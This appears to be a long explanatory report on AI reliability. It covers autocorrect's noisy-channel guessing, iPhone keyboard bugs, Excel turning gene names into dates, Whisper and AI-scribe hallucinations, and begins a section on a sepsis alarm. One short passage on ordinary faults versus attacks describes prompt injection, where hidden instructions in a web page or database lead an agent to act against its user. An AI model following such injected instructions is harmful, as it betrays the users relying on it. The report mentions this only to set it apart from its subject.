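# Reliability failures in AI systems, from autocorrect to high-stakes use

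## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

An AI system's reliability is how dependably it does its task in real use, including how it fails. Engineers have long assessed the reliability of aircraft, reactors and railway signals, and the same concern now applies to programs that correct spelling, transcribe speech, answer medical questions and write computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that these systems have become more reliable since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses.

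Most people encounter unreliable AI on their phones. Mariel Loveland, a New York singer-songwriter who writes home from concert tours, has an iPhone that changes "tour" to "your". The columnist Nicole Nguyen reports in Mint's *Everyone hates iPhone autocorrect. An update fixes one of the biggest problems* that when she tried it, "Tour is great" became "Your is great". Such mistakes raise the question of whether anyone should trust a drug dose to software that makes them.

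An autocorrect error is weak evidence about the reliability of a program that calculates drug doses, because the two systems use different data and are tested differently. But many AI systems work in the same basic way as autocorrect, which explains why similar errors turn up in all of them.

### A best guess, good or bad

Autocorrect, speech transcription and chatbots are all prediction systems. Developers train these systems on a large number of past examples. Given a new input, the system scores possible outputs and returns one that scores well. Autocorrect chooses among words, while a chatbot chooses among fragments of text and adds them one after another until it has an answer.

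The basic procedure always selects the highest-scoring candidate, even when its lead is small. If a keyboard scores three words at 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it inserts the first. It also inserts the first if the scores are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and the two results look equally definite on the screen. The procedure does not compare the output with what the person meant or with the facts. Developers can separately add a check, or a cut-off score below which the program leaves the input alone or passes the case to a person. Even a high score means only that the output fits patterns in the data, and an unusual word can be correct despite fitting those patterns badly.

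Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, has a component that both transcribes audio and predicts likely text, according to Scientific American's *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*. Its output can therefore read fluently but differ from what was said in the recording.

### Accuracy, reliability and their parts

*Accuracy* is the share of cases a system gets right, usually on a single try. Developers publish it more often than any other figure because it is easy to compute and compare.

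In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that is now under revision, the US standards institute NIST uses a definition of reliability from an international standard. Under that definition, a reliable item does what its users require, without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (the mix of inputs, users and surroundings in real use) and documented evidence.

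A claim that a program suggests drug doses reliably has to specify whether a dose 2% too high counts as a failure and whether the claim covers newborns. It also matters whether anyone has tested the version now running, because evidence about an earlier version may no longer hold once the developer changes the model or the data it draws on.

Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, whereas an accuracy score would count it as a success. They count it as reliable behaviour when the program detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. This definition is easier to remember but harder to test, because it leaves out the time and the conditions.

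One part of reliability is *consistency*, which means giving the same result when someone runs the same task again. Ordinary software is usually consistent, but programs based on language models often are not, because they have an element of chance in them. This includes agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. Consistency does not guarantee quality. David Obuchowski, a writer in Denver, has an iPhone that turns "please" into "Pleaae", and a keyboard that did so every time would be perfectly consistent.

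*Robustness* means continuing to perform well when the wording, format or surroundings change but the task does not. For example, a robust customer service system helps customers leave whether they ask to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". The ISO/IEC quality model for AI systems classifies robustness as part of reliability.

*Stability* means steady behaviour across reruns, small changes in input and software updates. It overlaps with consistency and robustness, but also covers change over time. In November 2025, iPhone owners complained on social media that their keyboards had become sluggish and too quick to replace normal words since the iOS 26 update, according to TechRadar's *You’re not bad at typing*. These complaints cannot establish an error rate, but they illustrate how users experience instability when they type as they always have and get different results.

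*Severity* is how much harm a failure does. An accuracy score doesn't measure it, because a formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failed task.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a reliable AI system to a reliable coworker. Such a person is right most of the time, but also gives the same answer today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can mostly fix. They summarize accuracy as how often a system fails and reliability as how it fails.

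### Two systems that are right 95% of the time

Even when two systems are equally accurate, the pattern of their errors can matter. In a hypothetical trial, a hospital gives two systems that suggest doses the same 1,000 orders, 50 of them for children, and each system gets 95% of the doses right. System A gets every adult's dose right and every child's dose wrong. System B's 50 errors are scattered among the patients with no pattern that anyone can find.

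With System A, the hospital can send all 50 children's orders to a pharmacist and let the program handle the other 950, all of which it gets right. With System B, checking 50 orders at random would catch two or three errors on average (5% of 50) and miss the other 47 or so. To catch them all, the pharmacist would have to check all 1,000 orders, so the program would save very little work. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that people can divide work with an AI agent when its failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable.

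System A is the better choice only if the hospital knows that it gets children's doses wrong. Until then, System A gives every child a wrong dose, which is arguably worse than System B's scattered errors.

The mix of patients also has to stay the same. If children make up 20% of the orders, System A's accuracy drops to 80%, and in a children's hospital it drops to zero, while System B still gets 95% right. System A's original figure depended on the particular set of patients, so NIST advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected use, and suggests breaking results down by segment of the data.

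Failures that vary randomly from run to run are easier to catch, because the system's answers will often disagree. Suppose the hospital runs System B twice on every order and its errors on the two runs are independent. About 95 of the 1,000 orders will then have one right and one wrong answer, and the pharmacist can check those orders. Only two or three orders will be wrong both times. System A would repeat its 50 mistakes. But independence is a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates as if the runs were independent.

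The pattern of a system's errors matters a great deal at 95% accuracy, but one could reasonably object that it would stop mattering if the system were accurate enough. If only one order in 100,000 went wrong, few hospitals would care whether it was for a child. Rabanser and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

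### What an error costs

How much an error matters depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does, whether anyone notices it, and whether anyone can undo it.

Pan and colleagues measure risk, roughly, as the probability of a failure multiplied by the average harm when one occurs. A failure that is a thousand times rarer than another is still the greater risk if it does more than a thousand times the damage. The average can mislead when most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as with agents. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power therefore assess probability and consequence separately. Rabanser and colleagues note that a part that rarely fails but fails disastrously may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but always harmlessly.

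Noticing an error and undoing it both reduce the harm it goes on to do. After computer makers added a trash can to the desktop, people presumably deleted the wrong files about as often as before, but they could now get them back. People have to notice an error before they can undo it, and whether they notice depends partly on what the error looks like. A misspelling is visible, but a wrong sentence in good English gives the reader no clue, which is the danger Scientific American describes in faulty transcripts. Even visible errors get through. A search of Obuchowski's messages turned up more than 50 with "Pleaae" in them over a few months, some from deeply personal conversations.

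A real dosing error can be compared with the keyboard example. In 2017 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US charity that works to prevent drug errors, surveyed health workers about texting medical orders. One respondent described a prescriber who texted an order to raise a young patient's dose of a controlled drug, without the two identifiers that would have made clear who the patient was. Staff thought the order was for an elderly patient on the same drug. The four factors apply to errors from any source, including this one, which software didn't make.

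| | "Tour" becomes "your" | Increased dose goes to the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it happen? | Some users see slips like it every day | Unknown |
| How much harm does it do? | Embarrassment, a puzzled reader | Dangerously weakened breathing |
| Does anyone notice? | Often, if the sender rereads the message | Not before the patient received the drug |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with one tap before sending or a second message after | Only in part: an emergency team gave naloxone, which counters opioids |

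The keyboard error is worse only in frequency, and even that comparison is uncertain because nobody has a good count of dosing errors. In the ISMP survey, 7% of respondents knew of an error or near miss involving a texted order, but that is a share of the people who chose to respond, and we can infer little from it about the share of orders that go wrong. Official records don't fill the gap because hospitals don't have to report most drug mix-ups, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution pointed out in its coverage of nurses who picked the wrong drug after typing only the first few letters of a name at a medicine cabinet.

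A single event can also belong in both columns. Another respondent told ISMP that autocorrect had changed the name of a drug in a texted order, and that the patient's pharmacy or ward had then dispensed the wrong one. The software had made the same kind of change it makes to "tour", but here the mistake was harder to notice and could harm a patient. A wrong drug name can still be a real drug name, and the person reading it had no reason to doubt it. Of the 742 US health workers who responded, 70% rated their concern about autocorrect at four or five on a five-point scale, the highest figure for any of the 12 risks listed. Many wanted the feature switched off on any device used for orders, since most people do not reread a message before they send it.

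ISMP disagreed with respondents who thought that texting was still safer than giving orders by telephone, partly because the listener on a telephone can read the order back. Reading back gives both people a chance to notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct. The same rate of slips therefore does less harm, even though the first statement is no more accurate.

### Ordinary faults and attacks

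All of these failures were unintentional, but people can also make AI systems fail on purpose. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows them against its user's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes such attacks from unintended failures, and NIST covers them mainly under security. Rabanser and colleagues likewise limit their tests to natural variation and accidental faults.

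This report covers ordinary faults rather than deliberate attacks. It includes transcription errors caused by a noisy room, for example, but not those caused by someone playing a sound designed to fool the software. It treats the two separately because testers can estimate the rate of ordinary faults by sampling a given mix of inputs, while an attacker looks for a rare input that causes a failure and uses it repeatedly. An average over normal use therefore reveals little about the danger from attacks. The two problems overlap, since a system that fails after a harmless change of wording may give an attacker something to exploit.

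## How does autocorrect work, and why does it change correct words?

Autocorrect guesses which word a person meant based on the words people usually write and the typing mistakes they usually make. When someone correctly types an unusual word that looks like a misspelling of a common one, autocorrect can change it to the common word.

### From word lists to probabilities

Early spell checkers compared each word with a dictionary and flagged any that were missing from it. This method overlooks errors that produce another real word, such as "minuets" for "minutes". These make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors, according to research cited in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026). The method also flags correct words that the dictionary lacks. A longer dictionary flags fewer correct words but overlooks more errors, because a misspelling of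 a common word is more likely to match a rare one, as when "very" is mistyped as "veery" (a North American thrush). Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about which problem was worse, but longer dictionaries worked better in practice.

Correcting a word is harder than flagging it. Doug McIlroy, who wrote the spell checker for the Unix operating system, left corrections out because he thought a long list of mostly implausible candidates would distract people more than help them. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, responded with a program that sorted the candidates by probability.

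Their *noisy-channel method* treats a typo as a correct word that picked up errors on its way to the keyboard. For each candidate word w, the program computes

P(w given the context) × P(typed letters given w)

and ranks the words by the result. The first factor is how likely the writer was to want w, before anyone looks at the letters. The second is how likely a person who wants w is to type those letters. By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability that the writer meant w, given what the writer typed.

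The 1990 program didn't use context, only each word's frequency in 44 million words of Associated Press news. For the second factor, it used tables of how often people drop, add, swap or substitute particular letters. Kernighan and colleagues filled in the tables by first treating every slip as equally likely. They ran the program on the typos in the news text, counted the slips that its corrections implied, and repeated the process with the new counts.

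One of those typos was "acress". The program gave "acres" a probability of 45%, "actress" 37% and "across" 18%. But the article had described a woman as a "stellar and versatile acress", so "actress" was almost certainly right. When Jurafsky and Martin redo the calculation with newer word counts, "across" narrowly beats "actress". Once they include the words on either side, "versatile" and "whose", the context favors "actress" by more than 100 to 1, and the method chooses it.

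Kernighan and colleagues also compared the program with three human judges on 332 typos that had two possible corrections and a clear majority verdict. The program agreed with the majority 87% of the time. It scored 77% using word frequencies alone and 80% using slip probabilities alone, so both factors helped. The individual judges scored 97% to 99%, but they could see the surrounding text and were very reluctant to decide without it. In about a fifth of the original sample, the judges thought the "typo" was what the author had meant to write.

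Adding context was difficult because most sequences of words never occur, even in a very large sample of text. A program that only counts sequences would treat the missing ones as impossible. In *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, Church and Gale (1991) tried several ways of estimating how likely a sequence is. They found that some were useless and concluded that context helps only if the estimates are very careful.

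### Where the finger landed

On a phone, even the typed letters are uncertain, because a fingertip is large compared with a key. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017), which describes Google's keyboard software, puts the error rate at 8% to 9% of letters. If slips were independent, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one. Phone keyboards would be miserable to use without some correction, so companies accept some wrong changes.

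Google's software applies the noisy-channel method to the positions of the taps. It centers a bell curve on each key, so a tap near the border between T and Y counts as evidence for both letters. It then looks for the words that best fit the whole series of taps, also considering how likely those words are. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) uses the same formula and compares it to the basic equation of speech recognition, with taps in place of sounds.

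A touchscreen senses the whole area of contact, but keyboards normally reduce this to a single point. Someone aiming for C can touch an area whose center falls on X. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google keyboard built to use the whole area. When 16 people copied phrases on it with autocorrect switched off, 3.60% of words were wrong, compared with 5.28% using the single point.

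The same experiment measured how a *language model*, the part of the software that predicts likely text, affects typing errors. Switching it on reduced the share of wrong letters from 5.72% to 2.59% on English phrases, but raised it from 2.91% to 6.81% on random strings of letters, which are hard to predict. Few people text random strings, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that a foreign name or a new acronym presents the same problem.

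A strong enough prediction can override even an accurate tap, so a person hits one key and gets another letter. To prevent this, the experimental keyboard accepted any tap close to the center of a key without using the language model. It also ruled out letters whose keys were too far from the tap.

Google's 2017 keyboard estimated how likely a word was from counts of short word sequences. Its language model had to fit into 5 to 10 megabytes, and the keyboard had to respond to each tap within about 20 milliseconds. Newer phones can run neural language models, which predict a word from much more of the sentence. Apple overhauled its autocorrect in 2023 to use the whole sentence and each user's own vocabulary. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, promised that the keyboard would learn the expletive it had been changing to "ducking" (Fortune, 2023). Since 2024, the iPhone has used the machine-learning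 models that Apple introduced with its Apple Intelligence features. Apple's announcements contain much less detail than Google's papers, so explanations of particular iPhone errors are partly guesswork.

### How "tour" becomes "your"

The noisy-channel method plausibly explains why autocorrect changes "tour" to "your", because T and Y are adjacent keys and "your" is a much more common word.

Suppose "your" is 100 times as likely as "tour" before anyone types a letter. A person who means "tour" types those letters with probability 0.95, and a person who means "your" types them by mistake with probability 0.02. The odds that someone who typed "tour" meant "your" are then

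100 × 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 2.1

or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 68%. The letters themselves are good evidence for "tour", since they are almost 50 times as likely if the writer meant it. But that is not enough to overcome starting odds of 100 to 1.

The table applies these numbers to 10,100 uses of the two words.

| Word the writer meant | Uses | Typed as "tour" | If the keyboard always inserts "your" |
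|---|---|---|---|
| "your" | 10,000 | 200 | 200 errors fixed |
| "tour" | 100 | 95 | 95 correct words spoiled |

The change reduces the number of errors from 200 to 95, but it also changes the word "tour" every time someone types it correctly. Like the hospital's System A, which got every child's dose wrong, the keyboard concentrates its errors on one group, people who write about tours.

Those people also have different habits from the average user. If a touring musician writes "your" only five times as often as "tour", the same calculation gives odds of almost 10 to 1 in favor of "tour", and the keyboard should leave the word unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues note that people rarely need more than 100,000 words, but they need the right ones. Their software can therefore add words and phrases from a user's earlier typing and contact list.

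Context could also help, but it may come too late. In "Tour is great", no earlier word suggests a noun, and the "is" that makes "Your" implausible comes only after the writer has finished the first word. Google's 2017 software could revise a finished word, for example by changing "food luck" to "good luck". In a laboratory test, this reduced the share of wrong words from 5.78% to 5.07%. But people do not expect a finished word to change, and a wrong revision is especially frustrating, so Ouyang and colleagues suggest revising only recent words and only when confidence is very high.

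### When a replacement is worth the risk

The most probable word is not always worth inserting, because a wrong change can do more harm than a right one does good. Let p be the probability that a change is right, B the benefit if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong. On average, making the change brings a benefit of p × B and a harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, and rearranging that condition gives

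p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong change does as much harm as a right change does good, the threshold is 50%, and the keyboard should change "tour" to "your" when there is a 68% chance that the writer meant "your". If a wrong change does four times as much harm as a right change does good, the threshold rises to 80%, and the keyboard should leave the word alone.

Wrong changes are probably worse than uncorrected typos. Most readers can decode "tjis", so correcting it to "this" helps only a little, whereas a wrong but real word can mislead them. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "you're far" becoming "you're fat".

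Google's 2017 keyboard replaces what someone typed only if another word scores higher by some margin. It also adds a penalty for changing a valid word. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar rule for spell checkers in general. A higher margin protects more correct words but leaves more typos uncorrected.

The right confidence threshold for changing a word depends on the message. In a texted drug order, a wrong change might do 99 times as much harm as a right change would do good, so autocorrect should change a word only if the change is more than 99% likely to be right. But a general-purpose keyboard has little information about what is at stake, so it cannot easily raise its threshold for such an order.

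The rule also assumes that the keyboard's probabilities are accurate. If only half of the corrections it rates 80% likely are right, it will change far too many words. Kernighan and colleagues tested their program for this kind of accuracy, called *calibration*. Among typos with similar scores, the share of corrections that agreed with the judges was fairly close to the probability the program gave. Removing either of the two factors made the match much worse.

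A keyboard can also suggest a correction without making it. A wrong suggestion distracts the writer only briefly and leaves their own word in place. A right suggestion is less useful than a right replacement, because the writer has to notice it and tap on it. If a wrong suggestion does 0.1 units of harm and a right one brings 0.5 units of benefit (also invented numbers), the threshold for suggesting a word is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If the threshold for replacing a word is 80% and the keyboard calculates a 68% chance that the writer meant "your", it should suggest "your" and leave "tour" in the message.

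Apple has added more gentle corrections like these. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) describes an automatic proofreading feature that suggests spelling and grammar corrections as people type. The feature arrived in September 2026, and Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you'll use all the time*, expects it to be among the update's most used. The iPhone also underlines words that autocorrect has changed, so writers who reread before sending can spot and undo a replacement.

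### Missing words, rare words and learned typos

Autocorrect can change a correct word because its dictionary lacks the word, because a similar word is more common, or because it has learned a mistake from its user.

The best-known example of a missing word is "cooperation". Some older spell checkers had only the hyphenated form, "co-operation", in their dictionaries. They changed the unhyphenated form to "Cupertino", the Californian city where Apple is based, and official documents went out referring to the "South Asian Association for Regional Cupertino". People now use the term *Cupertino effect* for any case in which a spell checker replaces a correct word that its dictionary lacks. Names are especially vulnerable. The New York Times once turned the football player DeMeco Ryans into "Demerol", an opioid painkiller. Spreadsheet programs make a related mistake when they convert gene names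 into dates.

In the noisy-channel formula, a word missing from the dictionary has a probability of zero. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, the word's score is zero even if the user typed it perfectly. A bigger dictionary helps, but even a large one can miss many of the words people use. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which a dictionary of 100,000 words lacked 27% of the distinct words in a set of web searches, including "google" and "multiplayer". Google later built a spelling system on the ten million most frequent words in a sample of web pages, but a list of that size inevitably includes many misspellings.

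Phones have less room to store words. Google's 2017 keyboard could hold a couple of hundred thousand at most, so it also scored the typed letters by how much they resembled a word, which gave an unfamiliar name some chance of being left unchanged. Users can also add missing words themselves. The columnist Nicole Nguyen's iPhone kept changing the name of the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz to "Alcatraz" until she added Alcaraz to her contacts.

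Autocorrect can replace a rare word even if it is in the dictionary, as it does with "tour" in the worked example. Nguyen's phone also sometimes changes "fog" to "dog", and F and D are adjacent on the keyboard. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, the phrase "two of thew", in which "thew" is a real but very rare word for muscular strength. If people type 95% of words correctly, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word.

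The result depends on how careful the typist is. If the typist got one word in 1,000 wrong instead of one in 20, and every kind of slip became rarer in the same proportion, "thew" would narrowly be the most likely word. A keyboard set up for an average typist will therefore correct a careful one too often. This may partly explain the complaint of David Obuchowski, the writer whose phone changes "please" to "Pleaae". He told Nguyen that autocorrect used to cope with sloppy typing, but that now "you could be careful and it's still going to corrupt your words".

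The phone more likely learned "Pleaae", which is not a word and so cannot be a case of a common word replacing a rare one. The iPhone keeps a personal dictionary, a hidden file based on what its owner types, and an Apple spokeswoman told Nguyen that unusual vocabulary can become part of it. She also said that people's frequent misspellings might cause some autocorrect problems. A and S are adjacent keys, so Obuchowski could easily have typed "Pleaae" a few times without noticing.

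Learning of this kind can reinforce itself. If the keyboard treats an uncorrected word as intended, each unnoticed "Pleaae", even one the keyboard inserted, makes the next more likely. The same learning is useful for a friend's unusual surname, and the software has no simple way to tell the two cases apart. Users cannot edit the personal dictionary. They can only erase it in the phone's reset settings, which removes the useful words along with the typos.

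### The iPhone complaints of 2025 and 2026

Some keyboard errors have causes other than bad guesses about words. A video that circulated in late 2025 showed someone pressing U on an iPhone. The U key responded on screen, but an H or a J appeared in the text. *iOS 18 and iOS 26 Autocorrect* (2025), a blog post that collected reactions, reported more than 10,000 comments on the video. The technology writer Nick Heer pointed out that one result contained the letters "thj", which occur in no English word. A preference for common words would not produce that, so something else was probably wrong. But neither Heer nor the blogger could reproduce the error, and Heer thought it might be intermittent or already fixed.

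Complaints continued through the winter, and TechRadar reported that the iOS 26.2 update had not fixed the problem. Apple released iOS 26.4 in March 2026 and listed better keyboard accuracy for fast typists among the changes. Apple's spokeswoman told Nguyen that, because of a bug, a key would sometimes expand on the screen during fast typing as if it had registered the tap, but no letter would appear in the text.

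The phone was dropping letters that people had typed, which also made autocorrect worse. A correction program can allow for a missing letter, but each omission makes the intended word a poorer match for the letters that remain. Better language prediction could have hidden some of the errors, but the fix was to record the taps properly.

Nguyen tested the update for The Wall Street Journal, in the column that Mint republished. She typed as fast as she could on an iPhone with iOS 26.4 and on another with an older version. On one attempt at "because we", the "w" went missing. Both phones got most words right, and the updated one made only slightly fewer errors. It still got single words wrong, while the older software more often produced whole phrases of gibberish.

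After Apple fixed the bug, Nguyen would still type "p" and see "o", which the spokeswoman said was an unrelated problem. The language models behind autocorrect had not changed, so it is unsurprising that "fog" still sometimes became "dog".

This was one reporter's informal comparison. Nguyen published no error counts and knew which phone had the update, and a different typist might have seen a larger or smaller improvement. The test supports Apple's account that the bug was real and that fixing it helped somewhat, but it doesn't measure how much. In a French opinion piece published in May, *Apple doit d'urgence améliorer l'auto-correcteur de l'iPhone avec iOS 27*, Godard (2026) still complained of absurd corrections and cited a post about the same frustrations that had more than two million views.

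Apple deliberately withholds some keyboard suggestions. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'A very light-touch form of censorship'* described a hidden list of words and phrases, thought to number at least 100,000, that the iPhone will not complete or let people enter by swiping. The list includes "Tibetan independence" and "NSA spies". A user who sees no suggestion for such a phrase might mistakenly blame poor prediction.

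The measured error rates come from laboratories and from Google's keyboards. In the 2017 test, volunteers typed more than 3,000 words after being told to type quickly and leave their mistakes alone, and the best version of the software got 5.07% of words wrong. The 2024 figures of 3.60% and 5.28% come from people who could fix their mistakes but had autocorrect switched off. The 2017 and 2024 figures are therefore not comparable, and neither set measures how often a phone changes a correct word in everyday use.

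That rate would be hard to measure, because someone has to know what the writer meant. In a laboratory, researchers know because they supply the text. In real messages, a company could count how often people undo a correction, but this would miss every wrong change the writer didn't notice.

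## What happened when such errors reached science, medicine, law and live computer systems?

An autocorrect error in a message to a friend usually does little harm, because the friend can ask what the sender meant. Similar errors have reached published research, patients' records, a murder case and a company's live database, where people noticed them later or could not easily undo them.

### Gene names that became dates

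Spreadsheet programs have a kind of autocorrect too. Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into one, which suits most people who keep accounts. But it also converts the names of about 30 human genes and proteins into dates, according to The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research*. It turned the gene SEPT2 into "2-Sep" and MARCH1 into "1-Mar".

A phone keyboard estimates what its user probably meant, while Excel follows a fixed rule that was not learned from data. Excel makes the same change every time under the same settings, but different settings can produce different results. For example, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reports a file in which the gene TAMM41 had become "Jan-41", apparently because the Finnish word for January is "tammikuu".

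Scientists first described the problem in 2004. To find out how common it was, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta wrote scripts to search 35,175 Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals, then opened every suspicious file by hand (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016). Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one corrupted gene name. Some errors were in the first few lines of a file, which suggested to the researchers that nobody had reviewed those files properly before publication.

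The errors cause the most trouble for other researchers, who often reuse these lists. A date in a column of genes is easy to spot, but it doesn't always reveal which gene it replaced. In 166 of the 987 affected files, readers had no other information to help them work out the original name. Scientists disagree about whether the errors have changed any scientific conclusions. Some think they rarely matter, while Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of a larger problem with spreadsheets, which silently introduce errors into files too long to check by eye.

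The 2016 paper received a lot of attention, and its lead researcher expected the errors to decline, but they did not. When Abeysooriya and colleagues searched a wider set of journals for the years 2014 to 2020, they found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with gene lists (30.9%), and the share hardly changed from year to year. This figure is higher than the 2016 paper's partly because the sample was different and partly because the new script caught more errors. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so some gene names had turned into dates and then into five-digit numbers, which the earlier script did not detect.

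The committee that names human genes eventually changed SEPT2 to SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1 (Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues, 2020, *Genenames.org*). It normally avoids such changes because a new name can cause confusion and even a wrong diagnosis. It made an exception because advising people to change their Excel settings had not worked. Renaming was possible only because Excel changed the names so predictably, and the same fix would not be practical for every word that a phone keyboard might change.

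The new names did not repair old files or help with other species, which have hundreds more gene names that Excel converts. In June 2022, well after the renaming, 28 of 81 newly published files with gene names still had date errors, according to *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing them. The tool could not always repair "Mar-01", because Excel had converted both of the old names MARC1 and MARCH1 to it.

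The spreadsheet programs have also changed, not always for the better. In the 2016 tests, Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice converted them, but by 2021 Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not. A laboratory that had moved to Google Sheets to avoid the problem would have lost its protection without doing anything, through a failure of stability in a program with no learned model.

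In October 2023, Microsoft added a setting that switches off Excel's automatic conversions, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Users have to find the setting and turn it on, and Microsoft's Fifadra acknowledges in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that it does not work while Excel is running a macro (a small program stored in the spreadsheet). Spoiled gene names were still "unfortunately common" in a major public collection of gene data in 2026, according to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*.

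### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, can produce text that matches nothing said in the recording. Researchers call these inventions *hallucinations*. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts of more than 13,000 clips with what the speakers had said. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of many people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to find or form words.

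About 1% of the Whisper transcripts that Koenecke and colleagues studied contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that sentence correctly, then added several more about someone who had no "terror knife" and killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages to be harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about a person.

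Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. A transcription service that is right for 99% of clips could therefore be much less accurate for some of the people who most need it. The researchers could notice the errors only because they had the recordings.

OpenAI has released newer versions of Whisper since those tests, but silence and background noise are still a problem. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of the program recordings with no speech in them. The small version invented text for 73% of the recordings, and the newer, larger one for 87%. They reduced these figures to 14% and 27% by adjusting the program's internal activity as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These percentages aren't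 comparable with the 1% from AphasiaBank, because the AphasiaBank clips contained speech.

Whisper's errors can also spread to other programs. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that developers have trained at least two other transcription programs on Whisper's output.

Many doctors now use *AI scribes*, which listen to an appointment and write the medical note. A scribe transcribes the conversation and then summarizes it, and the summary can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint for a sore wrist, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe missed the change and recorded the thumb splint as applied.

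In May 2026, the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, reported on 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. Testers had played two simulated appointments to each scribe. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed important details about mental health, according to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh*t Up* (2026). The invented information included referrals for blood tests that nobody had ordered.

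The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, correctly replied that these errors came from testing rather than real appointments. But about 5,000 Ontario doctors were already using scribes, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, had asked her own doctor to check the transcript after her visit.

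AI scribes have made errors in real clinics. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, such as drug allergies or blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. A fifth of those said it happened frequently. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that doctors at a Dutch heart clinic found their scribe had turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. It also reports that the doctors spent about 30% less time on paperwork.

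Some studies have found low error rates, which can be hard to reconcile with these reports. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of computer-written notes. The clinicians classed 1.47% of the sentences as invented and thought 44% of those could affect a patient's diagnosis or care, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a company in the field.

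A rate of 1.47% per sentence is higher than it looks, because a note has many sentences. If a note has 20 of them and the inventions fall at random, the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 26%

or about one note in four. The real figure would be lower if inventions cluster in a few bad notes. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would soon meet one either way, so a survey in which half the staff have seen an invention is compatible with a system that gets more than 98% of sentences right.

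The main safeguard in all these places is that doctors must read the note before signing it. Ontario requires this, and officials there say they have had no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Doctors may still not read the notes carefully enough.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it within hours. Epic, which makes the records software used in many US hospitals, sells a program that predicts sepsis. The program repeatedly calculates a risk score from a patient's vital signs, test results and other records. A hospital can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

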